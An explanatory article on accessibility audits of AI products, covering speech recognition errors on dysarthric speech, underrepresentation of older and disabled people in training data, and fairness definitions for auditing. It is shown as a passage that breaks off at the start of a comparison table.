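# Do AI Products Neglect Older and Disabled Users? What Accessibility Audits Have Found

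## What would it mean for an AI product to neglect older or disabled users?

Accessibility is the degree to which people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand a product. On an ordinary website it depends mostly on the page, such as whether the text has enough contrast and whether the buttons work from a keyboard. An AI product can meet those requirements and still serve a person poorly if its model works less well on that person's voice, face, writing or habits. Researchers have audited speech recognition, recommender systems, chatbots and AI-built websites for both kinds of problem. Their results bear on a concern, dating back to at least 2018, that companies build these products for an average user and neglect people who differ from the average.

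Voice assistants show the contrast most sharply. They depend on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, and current services get fewer than 5% of words wrong on typical speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) reports September 2025 tests of eight commercial services on recordings of people with dysarthria, which is speech made unclear by weak or poorly controlled muscles. For one severely affected man, the error rate ranged from 65% to 87% across the services. When he said "They carried me off on the stretcher", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a rambling sentence about a veteran. An assistant built on any of the eight services would have understood most of its buyers almost perfectly but been useless to him.

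Those percentages are word error rates (WER), the usual measure of speech recognition:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person actually said. Another man in the same recordings said "The misguided souls have lost their way", which OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed as "The soldiers have lost". With one wrong word and three missing out of seven, the WER is 57%. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. It also weighs all words equally, so, as Alsayegh and Masood point out, a transcript that turns "medicine" into "medication" scores the same as one that turns "celebration" into "medication".

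### Two populations that overlap

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Disability* (2023) that 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability. WHO's *Ageing* (2025) puts the number of people aged 60 and over at 1.1 billion in 2023 and projects 1.4 billion by 2030, about one person in six. Adding the two totals would count many people twice, though the size of the overlap depends heavily on what counts as a disability.

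Disability becomes much more common with age, but "older" and "disabled" are not interchangeable, because many older people have no disability and some younger people do. The Washington Group's *Country Disability Report United States* (2025), which uses a strict measure, finds a disability in 6.1% of Americans aged 18 to 29 and 32.6% of those aged 80 and over. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses a broader measure, and its figures rise from 7.1% at ages 16 to 24 to 72.3% at 85 and over, as The Brussels Times reports in *Almost quarter of adults aged 16+ in EU living with disability*. GSDRC's *disability prevalence* gives an older estimate covering many countries, taken from a 2014 study, of 12% for adults of working age and 39% for people aged 65 and over.

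Older people also differ widely from one another. Some 80-year-olds have physical and mental capacities similar to those of many 30-year-olds, according to WHO's *Ageing and health* (2025), and other people decline much earlier. But in later life, several conditions tend to occur together. *Older Users and Web Accessibility*, by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, lists the usual ones as weaker contrast and colour vision, less precise hand movements, trouble separating speech from background sound, and reduced short-term memory. Each may be too mild for a diagnosis, but together they can prevent someone from using a product that requires them to read pale grey text, hit a small button and remember what the last screen asked for.

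A 22-year-old blind student may have one profound impairment, long practice with specialised software and no difficulty with memory or touch. Testing a product only with people like that student will miss most of the problems a 78-year-old has with it, just as testing only with healthy 70-year-olds will miss the student's. Age also brings changes unrelated to impairment. WHO mentions retirement, moving house and the death of friends and partners, any of which can change what a person wants from a product that bases its suggestions on past behaviour.

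### Three ways to fail a user

An AI product most plainly fails people when they cannot operate its interface. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud or renders it in braille. It can announce a button only if the page's code gives that button a name. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C publishes and most accessibility laws rely on, list criteria for meeting such needs, such as text alternatives for images, sufficient contrast, and full operation from a keyboard. ISO's *W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025) describes the criteria as testable statements that do not depend on a particular technology. Software and human testers can therefore check an interface against them, which is called a conformance audit. W3C reports that the standards, though written for disabled people, also cover most of the needs of older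 users.

A conformance audit examines the interface, so it would find no fault with a voice assistant whose app has perfect contrast and well-labelled buttons but whose speech recogniser gets four out of five of a user's words wrong. That user can operate the product, but the model performs worse for them than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy drawn from a review of computing research, classifies this as a quality-of-service harm and lists three effects on the user: alienation, increased labour, and loss of the service or its benefit. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) explains the increased labour as the extra effort some groups must make before a model works as well for them as for others. Repeating a command four times is an example, and a log that records only whether the command finally succeeded would not show it.

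This happens with images as well as speech. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* that developers mostly train object-recognition software on photographs taken by sighted people. Blind users' photographs are more often blurred, badly lit or oddly framed, so the software makes more errors on them, although blind people are among those who rely on it most.

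Recommender systems can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to see. A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by predicting what that user will choose or like. It orders the films, products and posts on most large platforms and is the most common form of personalisation, which means changing what a product shows based on data about the person using it. A poor recommendation doesn't look like an error and the user scrolls past it, so only a comparison across many users can reveal that one group scrolls past more recommendations than another. Auditors make that comparison through disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average.

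A model may also work as its makers intended and still stereotype people or hide what they have written. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* calls these representational harms. It cites research showing that classifiers that score text for toxicity or sentiment are more likely to mark text as toxic or negative when it merely mentions disability. A platform that filtered posts by such a score could hide a wheelchair user's account of an ordinary day. Checking WCAG compliance or measuring an error rate cannot detect this. Auditors look for it by changing one detail in a text, such as the writer's age or a mention of deafness, and comparing how the system handles each version.

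These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If a device accepts only speech, its interface locks out people who cannot speak. Its model locks out people whose speech it gets 80% wrong, though they may notice no difference. Any of these failures can also harm people beyond their use of the product. Guo and colleagues give the example of software that infers emotion or personality from writing. It may misread autistic applicants, who may then lose the job if an employer's hiring system uses the result.

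### A gap between groups and an outright failure

A performance gap can mislead because it compares groups without measuring whether the product works for any of them. Suppose a speech recognition system has a word error rate of 2% for most speakers and 6% for speakers over 75. The older speakers get three times as many errors, but the system still works for them. Another system with a word error rate of 50% for everyone has no gap, but nobody can use it.

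Improvements can make the gap between groups even harder to judge. Suppose an update cuts a speech recognizer's error rate from 5% to 2% for typical speech and from 65% to 55% for dysarthric speech. Both groups benefit, and the difference between their error rates shrinks from 60 points to 53, but the ratio more than doubles, from 13 to 27.5. The company and its critics could therefore use accurate figures to reach opposite conclusions about whether the gap had narrowed.

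*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes comparative injustice, where some people get less than others, from non-comparative injustice, where people get less than they are due, whatever others receive. A critic who cares only about the comparison has to accept "levelling down", which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. The paper cites an American case, *Cazares v. Barber*, in which a student sued and won after her school kept her out of an honour society, partly because she was pregnant. The school district then cancelled the ceremony and left the programme, which made the students equal but gave her nothing she had asked for. A company could similarly make its speech recogniser perform equally for everyone by making it worse for fluent speakers.

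One alternative in that literature is sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether everyone reaches a decent minimum. It suits assistive uses well. Alsayegh and Masood left non-dysarthric control speakers out of their analysis for roughly this reason, because someone choosing a system for a dysarthric client needs to know whether it works for that client, not how much better it works for others. The decent minimum depends on both the use and the user. A rough transcript may be adequate for private notes but dangerous for instructions about medicine. A profoundly deaf person can't check captions against the sound and, as Guo and colleagues note, has to trust them, so the same WER does more harm than it would to a hearing person.

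Relative gaps still matter, because they are often the first sign that developers tuned a product on one group, and because a person who pays the same price for half the service has a complaint even if that half is usable. But a failure to meet the minimum is a different and more serious finding than a large gap above it. Researchers have also built formal criteria of fairness, most of them comparative.

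### Whose fault is it?

Two long-standing models of disability give different answers, and *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) compares them. The medical model treats disability as an attribute of a person, usually the result of a health condition or injury. Under this model, a man with dysarthria has a speech problem that makes his voice an unusual input for a speech recogniser, and the natural remedy is therapy or a special device. The social model treats disability as something that arises between a person and an environment. Under this model, his speech is an impairment, and it becomes a disability when he has to use a door, phone line or thermostat that responds only to typical speech. The WHO defines disability as an interaction between health conditions and environmental and personal factors, which is close to the social model.

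An auditor can attribute a high error rate to the speaker or to the interaction between speaker and machine. On the second view, the error rate describes the product, and its maker bears some responsibility. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026) take this view in *Unheard in the Digital Age*, arguing that the exclusion of people who stutter reflects how companies design and train speech technology.

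Auditors also count different people depending on which model they use. An auditor who sorts users by diagnosis will include a person whose chronic pain is well controlled and who meets few barriers, but may leave out someone with severe arthritis that falls outside the official definition. Both examples come from Newman-Griffis and colleagues. Sorting by diagnosis also leaves out older users with mild, undiagnosed impairments.

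The social model also has critics. Their main complaint, Newman-Griffis and colleagues report, is that it focuses so much on the environment that it plays down the body. The complaint has some merit here, because severe dysarthria blurs the sounds that distinguish words, and a software company can't restore them by changing its attitude. The social model is a good guide to where the fault may lie, but the charge of neglect depends on whether anyone could have done better.

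### What the charge of neglect requires

To neglect someone is to fail to give care that one could have given. The makers of an AI product neglect older or disabled users if the product works less well for them than for others, or fails them outright, and two other conditions hold. The makers must have known of the problem or been able to find it easily, and they must have been able to reduce it at reasonable cost. Neglect does not require malice. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe bias against disabled people in AI development as often unconscious, the result of design decisions that each look harmless.

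It also matters whom the product is for. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) distinguishes assistive technology, built for disabled people, from general-purpose systems, offered to the whole population. A company that sells to everyone cannot easily say that it did not expect disabled customers. The paper's example is biometric identification, where systems trained on the bodies of non-disabled people failed to recognise disabled people.

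The evidence that companies could have foreseen these problems is fairly strong, at least for speech. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) warned that unrepresentative data could produce bias against disabled people. A year later Guo and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, named the risk that smart speakers would not recognise people with speech disabilities, and noted that many ASR systems already worked badly for some older adults. They presented much of their list of risks as hypotheses for others to test, so the paper is better evidence that companies had reason to test their products than that they knew what they would find. Testing was also inexpensive. Alsayegh and Masood sent a public set of 732 recorded utterances from eight speakers to the eight services over two days, at roughly 5 to 30 US cents per minute of audio. A rarer condition, or two conditions in one person,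 is harder to test for, so companies have a better excuse for not knowing about failures in those cases.

Whether such failures can be avoided is more contested. According to the 2018 paper, IBM reduced a different bias in one of its systems by an order of magnitude after rebalancing the training data. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite 2023 work by Apple as showing that targeted engineering can significantly improve access for people with atypical speech, but they also report that error rates for people who stutter remain unacceptably high after such tuning. One older method of adapting a recogniser to a single speaker cuts errors by about 37%, which would bring a word error rate of 60% down to 38%, but it needs recordings from that speaker, who may find making them exhausting. Guo and colleagues add that disabled people may be so few in a dataset that current methods treat them as outliers,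 and that collecting more data from vulnerable groups raises ethical problems.

Some remedies do not require a better model. A company whose product cannot yet recognise a user's dysarthric speech can let them type the command or press a switch, and the difficulty of recognising that speech does not excuse leaving out those options. However, Alsayegh and Masood note that voice may be the only practical way to control a device for people who cannot use their hands, and a text box would not help them.

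## Why do systems trained on majority data serve smaller groups worse?

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, averaged over all the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group's influence on the finished model depends on its size. Suppose 95% of a speech recogniser's users have an error rate of 4% and the other 5% have an error rate of 30%. The average is:

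0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

An engineer then finds a change that lowers the majority's rate to 3.5% and raises the minority's to 35%:

0.95 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 35% = 5.075%

The average has improved, so the company ships the change, and the engineer may not even know that the minority group exists. With these group sizes, a one-point gain for the majority offsets a 19-point loss for the minority. The minority's error rate could have risen to 39.5% before the average stopped improving.

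Training can also favor the majority over smaller groups even when no engineer chooses that trade-off. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that hides a high loss for a small group. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) points out that researchers usually report mean performance over all users, which majority groups dominate, so testing tends to miss the disparity.

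Judging a product by its average error rate also discourages companies from helping the minority, even when they could do so without harming the majority. Cutting the minority's error rate from 30% to 20% would make the product much more useful to them, but it lowers the average by only half a point. Cutting the majority's rate from 4% to 3.5% lowers the average by nearly as much, though few of those users would notice.

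### When badly served users leave

Many companies retrain their models on data from their own users. Hashimoto and colleagues model what happens if people who get poor service give up on it:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ(t) is the average loss for that group under the current model. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new users. The group's share of all users becomes its share of the next training set.

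In the simplest version, users leave in proportion to the errors they get, so a group with a 30% error rate loses 30% of its members each round. The group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at bₖ/Rₖ, the number of arrivals per round divided by the error rate. If 950 majority users and 50 minority users join the speech recogniser each round, with error rates of 4% and 30%, the majority settles at 23,750 people and the minority at 167. The minority makes up 5% of newcomers but ends up as 0.7% of users, even though the model never got worse for them. Retraining on those users would then give the group about a seventh of its original weight.

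A system that starts out serving two groups about equally well can still end up failing one of them. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with a classifier and two groups of equal size. By chance, one group lost slightly more users, so the next model fit the other group slightly better, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the first group remained. They also proved that equal treatment is unstable whenever fitting one group better makes the model sufficiently worse for the others and users are sensitive enough to errors.

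These results come from a mathematical model, and there is less direct evidence that older or disabled people leave in this way. Neophytou and colleagues found lower usage among older listeners of a music service and suggest that poor recommendations may partly explain it, though low usage could also be the cause of the poor recommendations. The model also assumes that people are free to leave. Someone who can operate the lights only by voice may put up with a 30% error rate and stay in the data. Others may try the product once in a shop and never appear in the data.

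### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

A company could give small groups more weight in training, but it usually doesn't know which users belong to them. The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), needs no such labels. It trains the model against the worst mixture of users that lies within a set distance of the real one:

R_DRO(θ; r) = max E_Q[loss(θ)], over all Q within distance r of P

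P is the actual distribution of users, Q is an alternative mixture, θ is the model's settings, and r is how far Q may be from P. If r is large enough, one of the allowed mixtures consists entirely of the minority, so a model with a low DRO loss must serve that minority tolerably well. For a group with share α of the population, an r of (1/α − 1)² is enough. That is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for a group of 5%, so protecting very small groups requires guarding against mixtures very unlike the real population.

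In practice the method sets a threshold, ignores every example whose loss falls below it, and squares the excess for the rest. If the threshold for the speech recogniser is 10%, and everyone in a group has the same error rate, the majority drops out of the calculation. The proposed change raises the minority's excess from 20 points to 25, and its square from 400 to 625, so training would not make the change, even though it lowers the average error rate.

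Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They hired 1,000 people online to retype tweets from one dialect or the other using a system trained by either method. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Scores for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers simulated the long-term effects because a live experiment would have cost too much.

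DRO has a drawback for disabled users because it gives extra weight to every example with a high loss, including corrupted recordings and wrong transcripts as well as the speech of people with severe dysarthria. Statisticians traditionally discard such outliers to protect the model from noise. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data. They also advise against using DRO for decisions such as loans, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination. Later researchers have looked for better ways to choose the weights. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), for example, uses an adversary trained alongside the main model.

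### Who is missing from the data

Weighting the data differently cannot help people who are absent from it. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, checked the documentation of 92 face-image datasets used in facial recognition research. Only 24 came with any information about age. Five had documented age ranges that included people over 65, and only one of those, the Iranian Face Database, included anyone over 85. It covers 616 people, about five of them over 80.

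This is partly because students are convenient to recruit. A quarter of the datasets with age information drew on university undergraduates, and one consisted of 100 students aged 20 to 30 at Korea University. The age labels that existed were often crude. One dataset sorted celebrities into "young" and "old", and others relied on strangers guessing ages from photographs.

Five is a minimum, since some of the 68 datasets without age information probably contain older faces. But without age labels, nobody can use those datasets to test whether a system works for older people. Park and colleagues did not measure how models trained on these images perform, although they cite a US government report that found more false matches among older adults. Their count also predates the current practice of training on enormous collections of web images. These may include more older faces, though Park and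 colleagues suspect that older people's data is scarcer on the web too.

Recent work still finds gaps in data on disabled people. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, report that the main public datasets for self-driving research, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. They built a dataset that does, with over 28,000 images of people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs in a Montreal car park. Graduate students played all the users, so a model can learn from these images what a wheelchair looks like, but perhaps not how an experienced user moves in one. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle*, report that other datasets record that a wheelchair is present but not its type. Wheelchairs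 vary a good deal in frame and propulsion, so a dataset can include many wheelchair users and still lack most kinds of wheelchair.

The way data is collected can exclude people. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 704 public datasets of human movement, none of which showed disabled people playing sport, performing or doing everyday tasks. Wheelchair users may struggle to travel to a laboratory or get around its motion-capture equipment, and some of the poses researchers request could injure them.

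### Defaults built around a typical user

A product can also fail people through settings unrelated to its training data. A voice assistant normally decides that a speaker has finished by waiting for a pause of a certain length. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that these pause lengths suit typical adult conversation. The software cuts off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, even if it would have recognised every word.

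Choosing one setting for everyone can favour the majority even more strongly than training does. Suppose 60% of users need the assistant to wait half a second and 40% need it to wait two seconds. The single value with the smallest average distance from what people need is exactly half a second, which makes no allowance for the other 40%. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same mathematics to show how quickly a slight majority can come to determine the result. A longer wait for everyone would make the assistant feel slow to most people, but letting each user change the setting avoids the conflict.

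Other defaults are harder for a user to find or change. Lin and colleagues describe banks' voice checks that assume a customer's voice stays the same and can lock people out of their accounts when age or illness changes it. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper processes audio in 30-second stretches. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* that it began to repeat itself on longer recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, some of whose spontaneous answers ran to two minutes. Cutting the audio into overlapping pieces reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

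### Markets and teams

Companies have a commercial reason to start with the largest group. Jutta Treviranus, founder of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University, argues in *The tyranny of the average* (University Affairs) that economies of scale lead companies to design for the needs most people share. Park and colleagues observe that older adults are often not the intended users of new technology.

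In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), Treviranus adds that the tools for building AI are largely inaccessible, which keeps disabled people off the teams that decide what a product is for and which failures matter. She rejects the idea that inclusion costs more, and says her centre's economic modelling shows savings in the medium to long term because flexible systems need fewer later repairs, but she gives no figures. These are informed opinions from people who work in the field. They don't measure how companies set priorities or whether teams with disabled members build better products.

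Cost is a weak explanation for why companies as large as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft would leave out people with speech disabilities. All five joined the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois programme that collects recordings from these speakers. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, by the Google researchers Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), describes adding such recordings to a speech recogniser's training as an easy step that needs few extra resources. Gathering the recordings is more expensive, since accurate transcripts of conversation may require speech therapists.

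### Are disabled people too unlike one another for more data to help?

Treviranus doubts that adding data can solve the problem. Since 1979 she has asked people she meets what they need in order to thrive, and she calls the pattern their answers form when plotted the "human starburst". About 80% of the needs cluster in the central fifth of the plot, and the remaining 20% are spread across the rest. Most disabled people's needs are in that outer area, far from the average and from one another. Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, concludes that a model would still favour the average even if its training data included disabled people in proportion to their numbers. Her survey is informal, so the starburst is better treated as an illustration of her argument than as evidence for it. *Outlier bias*, a paper on using AI to map kerb ramps, makes a similar argument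 about wheelchair riders and people walking with service animals.

Treviranus's best-known example concerns a friend who travels backwards in a wheelchair, pushing with her feet. Treviranus told the podcast This is HCD that Ontario's transport ministry asked her centre in 2013 to try out models for automated vehicles. She tested them with footage of this friend at a junction, and every model would have driven on and run her over. The developers promised to fix this with more data on wheelchair users, and in some cases gave that data extra weight. When Treviranus tested the models again, they produced the same result with greater confidence, because the new data had strengthened the link between wheelchairs and forward movement.

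Treviranus calls this an anecdote and does not name the systems. The disability-rights organisation DREDF, which retells the story in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, also classes it as anecdotal. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend called Adam who moves in the same way, but she only predicts that machines will misunderstand him and mentions no test. The story is therefore weak evidence about present-day vehicles. But a danger that affects very few people may only ever produce anecdotes, and Treviranus complains that risk assessments dismiss such harms for this reason.

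She is right about proportion. In the speech recogniser example, the 5% were already represented in exact proportion to their numbers, yet the change improved the average at their expense. Giving both groups equal weight would have reversed the decision, because the change raises the equally weighted average from 17% to 19.25%. But extra weight did not help in the wheelchair test, because the added data showed wheelchair users but not the way this person moved. Footage of people moving backwards might have helped, as might a system that tracked where a person was heading, but someone would first have had to know that anybody travels that way.

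Speech research contradicts her stronger claim, that disabled people have no common pattern for a model to learn. Tobin and colleagues trained a model on data that included recordings of people with speech disabilities, which made up less than 1% of the total. This cut errors by a third for other speakers with speech disabilities, who were not in the training data, with no significant loss for typical speech. If these voices had nothing in common, recordings of some speakers could not have helped the model understand others. Errors fell by as large a proportion for severely affected speakers as for mildly affected ones.

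The patterns that are useful for training may be shared by groups smaller than "disabled people" but larger than one person. Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database*, got better results for individual speakers by training on several people with dysarthria together than by training on each person alone. But *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) found that training separately for each cause of dysarthria worked better than mixing the causes, at least for judging severity. That result comes from a single training run per model.

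Targeted data has also helped with images. Huang and colleagues took recorded and computer-generated human movements, fixed the figures' legs to a virtual wheelchair and rendered 70,000 images for each training set. Models tuned on these images became better at detecting real wheelchair users and locating their limbs. But the method assumes that everyone has four limbs, so it leaves out wheelchair users with amputations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that simply deleting a limb from the figure would not represent them.

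The outlier argument applies much less well to older people, because many of them share the same mild impairments and developers can recruit them in large numbers. When a face dataset includes no one over 30, the gap comes from the researchers' choice of whom to photograph.

For people with rare disabilities, collecting more data may be impossible or unwise. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability and human rights scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that some groups are too small and varied for representative data, and that their rarity makes people in them easier to identify from any data collected. She points to personalisation as an alternative. Tobin and colleagues found that personalised speech models still made fewer errors than their shared model. But each personalised model needs recordings that its user may struggle to make, and it may become less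 accurate over time.

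## Which definitions of fairness do audits use, and do they fit age and disability?

An auditor who wants to report that a product is unfair first has to choose a rule for what counts as fair, and that choice can decide what the audit finds. Suppose a speech recogniser has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are disabled. Its word error rate is 5% for the 900 non-disabled users and for 80 of the disabled ones. For the other 20, who have severe dysarthria, it is 55%. The average for disabled users is:

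(80 × 5% + 20 × 55%) / 100 = 15%

The 15% error rate is an average for the disabled users, and none of them individually has that rate. It suggests that the product works rather badly for disabled people in general, when it works well for most of them and is useless to a fifth. The average for all 1,000 users is 6%, which suggests no problem.

Computer scientists have written many definitions of fairness that go beyond a single average. They had mostly race and gender in mind, according to *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, by Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham, so it is an open question how well the definitions suit disability and age.

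### Rules for products that make decisions

*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, by the IBM researcher Shari Trewin, separates systems that hand something out, such as loans or job interviews, from systems that help people communicate. For systems that hand something out, the simplest rule is demographic parity, also called statistical parity. It requires every group to get the favourable decision at the same rate:

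Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires a system to say yes to the same share of people in each group. In Trewin's example, an AI system chooses 20 people to interview from 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are disabled. Under demographic parity, one of the 20 should be disabled, but it can be any of the 50. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a company could pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy this definition. This can happen by accident when the system has little data on the second group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, add that a company might do it on purpose, to "prove" that the group performs badly.

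Hardt and colleagues proposed a rule called equalised odds, which takes account of the right answer:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalised odds, where Y is the true answer, suits yes-or-no checks whose results someone can verify, such as a bank's voice login. The login must admit the same share of genuine customers (Y = 1) in each group, and the same share of impostors (Y = 0). A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the genuine customers. A bank could satisfy it by relaxing the check for customers with dysarthria until 95% of them got in, the same share as other customers, even if the relaxed check also let one impostor in five into their accounts. Equalised odds would not allow this unless impostors got into other customers' accounts just as often.

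Another rule concerns what a positive result means. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls it sufficiency, and for positive results it requires:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

If a condition is more common in one group than another, no system can satisfy both sufficiency and equalised odds, except in very restrictive cases. Suppose a phone app screens for dementia, and at every age it detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In an older group where 20% have dementia, 69% of the people it flags have it. In a younger group where 1% have dementia, only 8% do. The app satisfies equalised odds but not sufficiency, because an alert is much more likely to be correct for someone in the older group.

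All these rules compare groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing people instead. Their rule, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task at hand. Mx gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures how far the probabilities for x and y differ. If two job applicants are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. The rule suits hiring and lending, where people can at least argue about what makes two applicants alike. But Dwork and colleagues call defining d one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the definition to be public, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

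### Rules for products that serve everyone

A speech recogniser does not accept or reject its users, so the natural rule is equal error rates. This is a form of what *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls equality of accuracy:

E[loss | A = 0] = E[loss | A = 1]

One definition of fairness requires the average error, E[loss | A], to be the same for each group A. When the loss is word error rate, this definition requires speech recognition software to get the same share of words wrong for disabled and non-disabled speakers.

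Worst-group performance judges a product only by the group it serves worst. A developer who trains a model by this rule tries to minimise:

max over all groups g of E[loss | A = g]

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) lists minimax group fairness, which judges a system by its results for the worst-served group, alongside distributionally robust optimisation. Robust optimisation can protect groups that nobody has identified, but an auditor has to choose which groups to compare before reporting which one fares worst. Minimax fairness suits products whose failures are dangerous, such as software that detects pedestrians, because excellent results for people on foot cannot offset poor results for people in wheelchairs.

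For recommender systems, the equivalent of equal error rates is equal usefulness:

U_g ≈ U_h for all groups g and h, where U_g is the average usefulness of the recommendations to users in group g

A music service can recommend the same songs to everyone without being equally useful to everyone, if usefulness is, for example, the share of recommended songs that a user plays to the end. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of demographic parity in which each item has a similar chance of being recommended in every group. A music service could achieve that by playing everyone the current charts, which would probably please 20-year-olds more than 80-year-olds.

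Felfernig and colleagues also propose an accessibility score for recommenders:

ACC_g = Σ sat(q, C, g) / |Q|, summed over every q in Q

Q is the set of recommended items and parts of the interface, and C is a list of accessibility criteria, such as whether people with visual impairments can use the system. For each element of Q, sat is a score from 0 to 1 for how well it meets those criteria for group g. Felfernig and colleagues call a system inclusive if the average score is about equal for all groups. They don't test the formula on a real recommender, and an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a video service's search box, list of films and explanations each score 1 for blind users, and its play button scores 0. The service's average is 0.75, even though blind users can't watch anything.

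### A fixed standard instead of a comparison

WCAG conformance would not allow that. A page conforms only if it meets every criterion at the chosen level, so the unusable play button fails the page however good the rest is. The thresholds are the same for everyone. At the commonly required AA level, for example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. Auditors don't compare groups of users and need no data about who the users are. But conformance does not measure how easily anyone can use the page. On a fully conforming page, a task might still take a blind user five times as long as a sighted user.

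A company can equalize error rates by making its product worse for non-disabled users, but it cannot conform to WCAG by making a page worse for sighted people. In the speech example, raising the error rate of the 900 non-disabled users from 5% to 15% would give both groups the same average, while 20 of the disabled users would still have an error rate of 55%. The company could also narrow the gap by focusing on the 80 disabled users it already serves well. Cutting their error rate from 5% to zero would lower the disabled average to 11% without helping the other 20.

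No company is likely to spoil its speech recogniser deliberately. The risk comes from training methods that enforce parity automatically, since they may find it easier to worsen one group's results than to improve another's. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* argues that many existing methods do this, and proposes minimum standards for every group instead:

E[loss | A = g] ≤ τ for every group g

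τ is the highest acceptable error rate. This brings the fixed threshold of WCAG to the performance of a model. Hardt and colleagues offer a defence of comparative rules. A company that must serve all groups equally bears the cost of its poor accuracy for some of them, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The incentive is real, but it works only if better data can solve the problem. If a company can't yet make its software understand severe dysarthria, equal error rates leave it no way to comply except by making the software worse for others.

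Accessibility Standards Canada says its standards set "equity-based" requirements instead of focusing on technical minimums, and its *Technical guide* explains equity as enabling everyone to achieve the same outcomes. Its voluntary AI standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), was written by a committee chaired by Jutta Treviranus and uses neither parity nor fixed thresholds. In the edition published by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the drafters accept that precise, testable specifications are best for compliance, but argue that disabled people's needs and uses of AI are too varied, and are changing too much, to be specified that way. They may be right, but auditors will find it harder to fail a product without a threshold.

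### Which rules find the 20 speakers?

The table applies the rules to the speech example, treating the 100 disabled users first as one group and then with the 20 counted separately. It rests on two further assumptions: the voice assistant responds to every command, rightly or wrongly, and it wakes for 45% of the calls made by the 20 and 95% of the calls made by everyone else.

| Rule | All 100 disabled users as one group | The 20 as a separate group |
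|---|---|---|
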